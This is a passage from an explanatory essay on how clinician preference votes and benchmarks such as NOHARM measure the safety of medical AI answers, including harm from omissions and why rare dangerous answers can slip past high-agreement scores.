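It also doesn't account for the size of the difference, so a one-point gap between two good answers overturns a clinician's overall judgment just as a dangerous error would. When both answers are dangerous, one still wins, so a model could rank well by being slightly less dangerous than its opponents.

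A fairer correction would reverse a vote only when the chosen answer failed on harmlessness and the rejected one did not. A developer could more simply exclude models whose failure rate on the same cases is too high, then use votes to choose among the rest. Either approach needs to be checked against new ratings from other clinicians, because the adjustment itself makes the ranking fit the existing ratings better, so agreement with them is little evidence that it works.

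### The reasons clinicians give

Clinicians who explained their votes on MedArena mentioned depth and detail (about a third of comments) more often than accuracy (about a fifth). About a tenth of comments concerned references or up-to-date guidelines. Only 9.7% of votes came with a comment, and Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to assign each comment to one category.

The reasons for preferring an answer varied with the task. Depth and detail accounted for 75% of the comments on documentation, such as note templates, while presentation and clarity accounted for 60% of those on explaining things to patients. There was no category for safety, so a comment about a missing warning could have been counted under detail or accuracy.

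These clinicians may care about accuracy at least as much as detail, since voters can't choose between two correct answers on accuracy. Some comments on accuracy were very specific. One clinician recognised a sign of Alzheimer's disease in a tissue image and noted that one model had invented a different feature. Another dismissed both answers as wrong. But most voters left no comment, and those who noticed a striking error may have been more likely to write one.

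Formatting was more strongly associated with votes than the comments suggest, and few clinicians are likely to cite bold text as their reason for preferring an answer. Between equally strong systems, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text won about 65% of the time, and one with more lists won about 40%. Bold text and lists often appear together, so their separate effects are hard to estimate.

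### When physicians compare AI answers with physicians' answers

In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses*, Brooks, Blankson and colleagues (2026) asked 52 physicians to rank answers to patients' questions from Reddit. Each question had one answer from GPT-4, one from Meta AI and one from a verified physician. GPT-4's answer ranked above the physician's in 78% of 150 rankings.

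This result is weak evidence about safety. Raters were asked to rank the answers by which "most appropriately answers the question", and nobody rated them for harm. Brooks and colleagues acknowledge that physicians may have understood preference differently, and they suspect that fluency, organisation and formatting helped the AI answers. The physicians' answers were forum posts, often conversational and loosely structured.

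*Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to 70 real requests for advice about medicines. Three physician evaluators with different levels of experience preferred the physicians' answers in 97% to 100% of cases. They also found factual errors in 33% to 56% of ChatGPT's answers, compared with 6% to 17% of the physicians'. But the evaluators agreed much more on which answer was better (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94) than on which answers contained errors (0.49), so the errors they noticed can't fully explain their preferences.

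Physicians seem to mark an answer down when they recognise it as harmful. According to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, Armbruster and colleagues found in 2024 that the few ChatGPT answers physicians considered potentially harmful also received lower scores for usefulness or correctness.

The wording of the question can matter more than who answers it. In *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, 20 physicians compared radiologists' reports with AI versions in plainer language. They preferred the radiologists' reports in 74% of 200 evaluations but judged the AI versions better suited to patients in 81%. So in at least 55% of evaluations, a physician preferred the radiologist's report but thought the AI version was better for the patient. Clinicians may choose the answer they would rather read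 themselves, so developers of products for patients should ask them explicitly which answer would be safer for a patient to follow.

### Harm from what an answer leaves out

MOOVE's ratings depend on a clinician noticing what is wrong with an answer or missing from it. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by having specialists decide in advance what each case requires. NOHARM uses 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor at Stanford asked a specialist for advice. For each case, the team listed possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, 4,249 in all. Three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9.

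A rating of 7 or more means that an answer should recommend the action, and 3 or less means that it should not. The further the rating is from the middle of the scale, the more severe the error. Omitting an action rated 9 or recommending one rated 1 is a severe error, but only if all three physicians agree. A language model then checks which actions each answer recommends. It agreed with physicians slightly more than they agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.80 against 0.78).

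In the 2026 revision, models made at least one severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. More than 80% of severe errors were omissions. A control that recommended doing nothing made a severe error in 37% of cases, more than any model, so an answer can be dangerous even if it recommends nothing harmful.

These percentages don't predict how many patients would come to harm. The automatic grader was strict and often counted an action as omitted if the answer only implied it. A doctor might well order a test that the answer left out. The percentages are more useful for comparing models, since the same grader scored every model on the same cases.

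David Gringras of Harvard's school of public health makes a related criticism of common AI safety benchmarks, which penalise harmful statements but not harmful omissions. Gringras's test, IatroBench, scores the two separately on 60 clinical scenarios.

If most severe errors are omissions, as the NOHARM results suggest, a clinician who prefers the more complete answer will often be choosing the safer one. Seeing two answers side by side may also help clinicians notice an omission, such as a test that only one answer recommends. But more recommendations do not reliably make an answer safer. In the first version of NOHARM, the number of actions a model recommended had no significant correlation with its number of harmful errors (−0.17). To choose the safer answer, clinicians would have to prefer the right details, and those who vote after a quick skim may reward any details.

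One of NOHARM's cases shows how a harmful recommendation can be appealing. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug but wanted to continue treatment. The stronger answer recommended cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. The weaker one cited her wishes and the lack of alternatives, and proposed a slower infusion with monitoring every 15 minutes and other drugs to prevent a reaction. Because it was detailed and respected her wishes, a patient could easily prefer it, and so might a clinician outside the specialty.

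NOHARM also provides evidence that preference and safety can go together. Across the 31 models in its first version, safety had a correlation of 0.64 with scores on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). This comparison avoids a problem in MOOVE, where different models had different cases. It is still limited because the public cast the votes on general questions, and because the models ranged from weak to very strong, which tends to raise a correlation. Even so, LMArena scores left about 59% of the variation in safety unexplained.

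The newer results also conflict with physicians' ratings of general models and clinical tools. In the *Nature Medicine* study, physicians scored general models above two clinical tools, but on NOHARM, four clinical systems that search medical sources did better as a group than four leading general models. The two studies may have tested different clinical systems, but a clear, well-presented answer can earn high ratings while leaving out actions that specialists consider essential.

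The NOHARM team also ran a randomised study in which 101 physicians wrote plans for six cases each, with access to GPT-5.4 for two of the cases. Access improved their plans, but they left out many of the model's appropriate recommendations. If they had adopted every recommendation from the model, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the model's own. Physicians therefore don't always act on the safer advice even when they have it, though some may have had good reasons or little time.

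### When harm is rare

Even a score that agrees closely with clinicians' overall judgments can be unsafe if dangerous answers are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are dangerous and belong at the bottom of the ranking, but a score puts them at the top and orders the rest correctly.

The 1,000 answers make 499,500 pairs. The score is wrong only on the 19,600 pairs (20 × 980) that combine a dangerous answer with a safe one. It therefore gets 96% of pairs right, which would be an outstanding result in any of the validation studies so far, even though it ranks the 20 dangerous answers, which nobody should see, above all the others.

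A second score puts the 20 dangerous answers at the bottom, where they belong, but orders only 90% of the other pairs correctly. On pairwise accuracy, it loses to the first score. The difference becomes obvious when a developer generates five answers to each question and shows the user the one with the highest score:

| | Dangerous answers at the top | Dangerous answers at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
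| All pairs in the right order | 96% | 90% |
| Users who see a dangerous answer | 9.6% | Almost none |

Without any selection, 2% of users would see a dangerous answer. With the more accurate score, almost five times as many would, because it selects a dangerous answer whenever any of the five is dangerous.

Such a score looks better when the harm is rarer. If a share *p* of answers is dangerous, the score gets about 2*p*(1 − *p*) of pairs wrong. At *p* = 18%, the failure rate of MOOVE's most preferred model, the score gets 30% of pairs wrong, and a validation study would probably reveal the problem. At *p* = 0.2%, it gets only 0.4% wrong, so a study would be more likely to miss the problem.

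A developer therefore has to examine dangerous answers separately, and random samples contain few of them. If 2% of answers are dangerous, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of including none. Elhassan and colleagues describe general surgery as a safe haven because none of its 41 answers failed, but that result would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 7%. Distinguishing a system that fails 2% of the time from one that fails 1% of the time takes about 2,300 rated answers from each. Deliberately including difficult cases would reveal errors with far fewer ratings, but the failure rate would no longer describe ordinary use.
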